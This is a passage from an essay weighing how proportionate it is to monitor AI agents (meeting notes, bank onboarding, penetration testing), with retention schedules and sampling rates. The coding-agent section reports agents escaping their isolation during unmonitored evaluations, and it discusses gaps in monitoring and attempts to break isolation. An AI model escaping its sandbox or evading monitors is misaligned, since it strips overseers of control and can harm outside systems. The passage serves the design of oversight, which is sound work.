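Monitoring the meeting-notes agent is meant to prevent wrong summaries and stop notes from reaching the wrong people, which is a legitimate but modest aim. A permanent archive of what everyone said would help settle disputes about a summary, but it fails the third question because the people who were in the room can correct the summary within days. If the company also asks attendees to check a random sample of 100 summaries a quarter, it can estimate the error rate without showing a private discussion to anyone new. Managers shouldn't use the recordings to judge who contributed most, since that is a separate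 aim that needs much stronger justification.

This answer assumes that attendees notice mistakes. If they stop reading the summaries, they may miss some, and colleagues who weren't at the meeting may act on a decision that nobody made. The company can test the assumption by having attendees check 50 summaries they had already accepted against the recordings before the recordings are deleted. If they find many serious errors, the company should add an automated comparison of each summary with its recording, which would not require keeping the recordings any longer.

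**The onboarding agent.** Monitoring has more important aims here, since a mistake can leave someone without an account or expose her finances. The staged retention schedule proposed earlier satisfies the third question, because after 30 days reviewers can answer most complaints from the tool calls and risk notes, without the agent's reasoning. The remaining burden falls on people who did nothing to attract attention. If reviewers read 1,000 random runs a quarter and the second classifier sends them about 100 a year, they will open about one file in 240, not counting targeted checks. That much intrusion seems reasonable, because it lets reviewers find errors that applicants can't see.

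Macnish argues in *An Eye for an Eye* that only certain benefits and harms should count in judging proportionality. The bank should therefore leave out any savings from using the traces to rank clerks, because a benefit unrelated to the stated aim can't make the monitoring proportionate.

The bank should check the assumption that complaints arrive 20 days after the run on average. If applicants usually discover a false risk note only when another bank refuses them, the average might be 120 days. Under the same exponential model, the tool calls and risk note would then still be available for only 78% of complaints. In that case, the bank should keep those two items for a year, which would cover 95%, and leave the retention period for reasoning and scans unchanged.

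A coding agent that can break into computers may harm thousands of people who have no connection with the firm, and it can do so within hours. A check that begins after a complaint would come too late. Isolating the agent and monitoring it less would be less intrusive, but in July 2026 OpenAI's agents got past their isolation during evaluations that the company's monitors of agent reasoning didn't cover. The firm should therefore both isolate the agent and monitor it continuously, including during tests.

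The burden is also easier to justify because it falls mainly on a few specialists and on clients who have agreed to the work. Hadjimatheou includes people who handle sensitive chemicals among those who can expect overt monitoring, and these specialists are in much the same position. However, the traces will contain clients' code and passwords, so the firm should remove the passwords before storage and could let clients hold the records.

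The choice of trigger matters more than the amount of recording. A classifier that looks for attack code would flag nearly every run, because attacking systems is the agent's job. It is much better to check whether the target is on the client's permitted list. The software can block a command aimed at an address not on the list and alert someone at once. The firm should log these blocked attempts even when they caused no harm. Sidhu and colleagues note that other high-risk industries routinely collect near misses, while AI has no widely adopted system for collecting them.

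People who read the log also need to be able to understand and act on what they find. Jenkins and colleagues say that effective oversight requires the power to intervene, enough information to understand the situation, the authority to act and a procedure to follow. An on-call engineer who has to wake a director before stopping the agent lacks that authority. The 90-day period allows for the time it can take to discover a problem. In OpenAI's case, about two months passed between the earliest related activity and the investigation.

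The proposal assumes that the agent might reach outside systems. If the firm ran the agent on machines with no connection to any network, and people carried approved results out by hand, the agent couldn't attack anyone during a run. The firm could then concentrate on inspecting what is carried out and delete unflagged traces after 30 days. It would first have to pay people to try to break the isolation, and return to the longer retention period if they succeeded.
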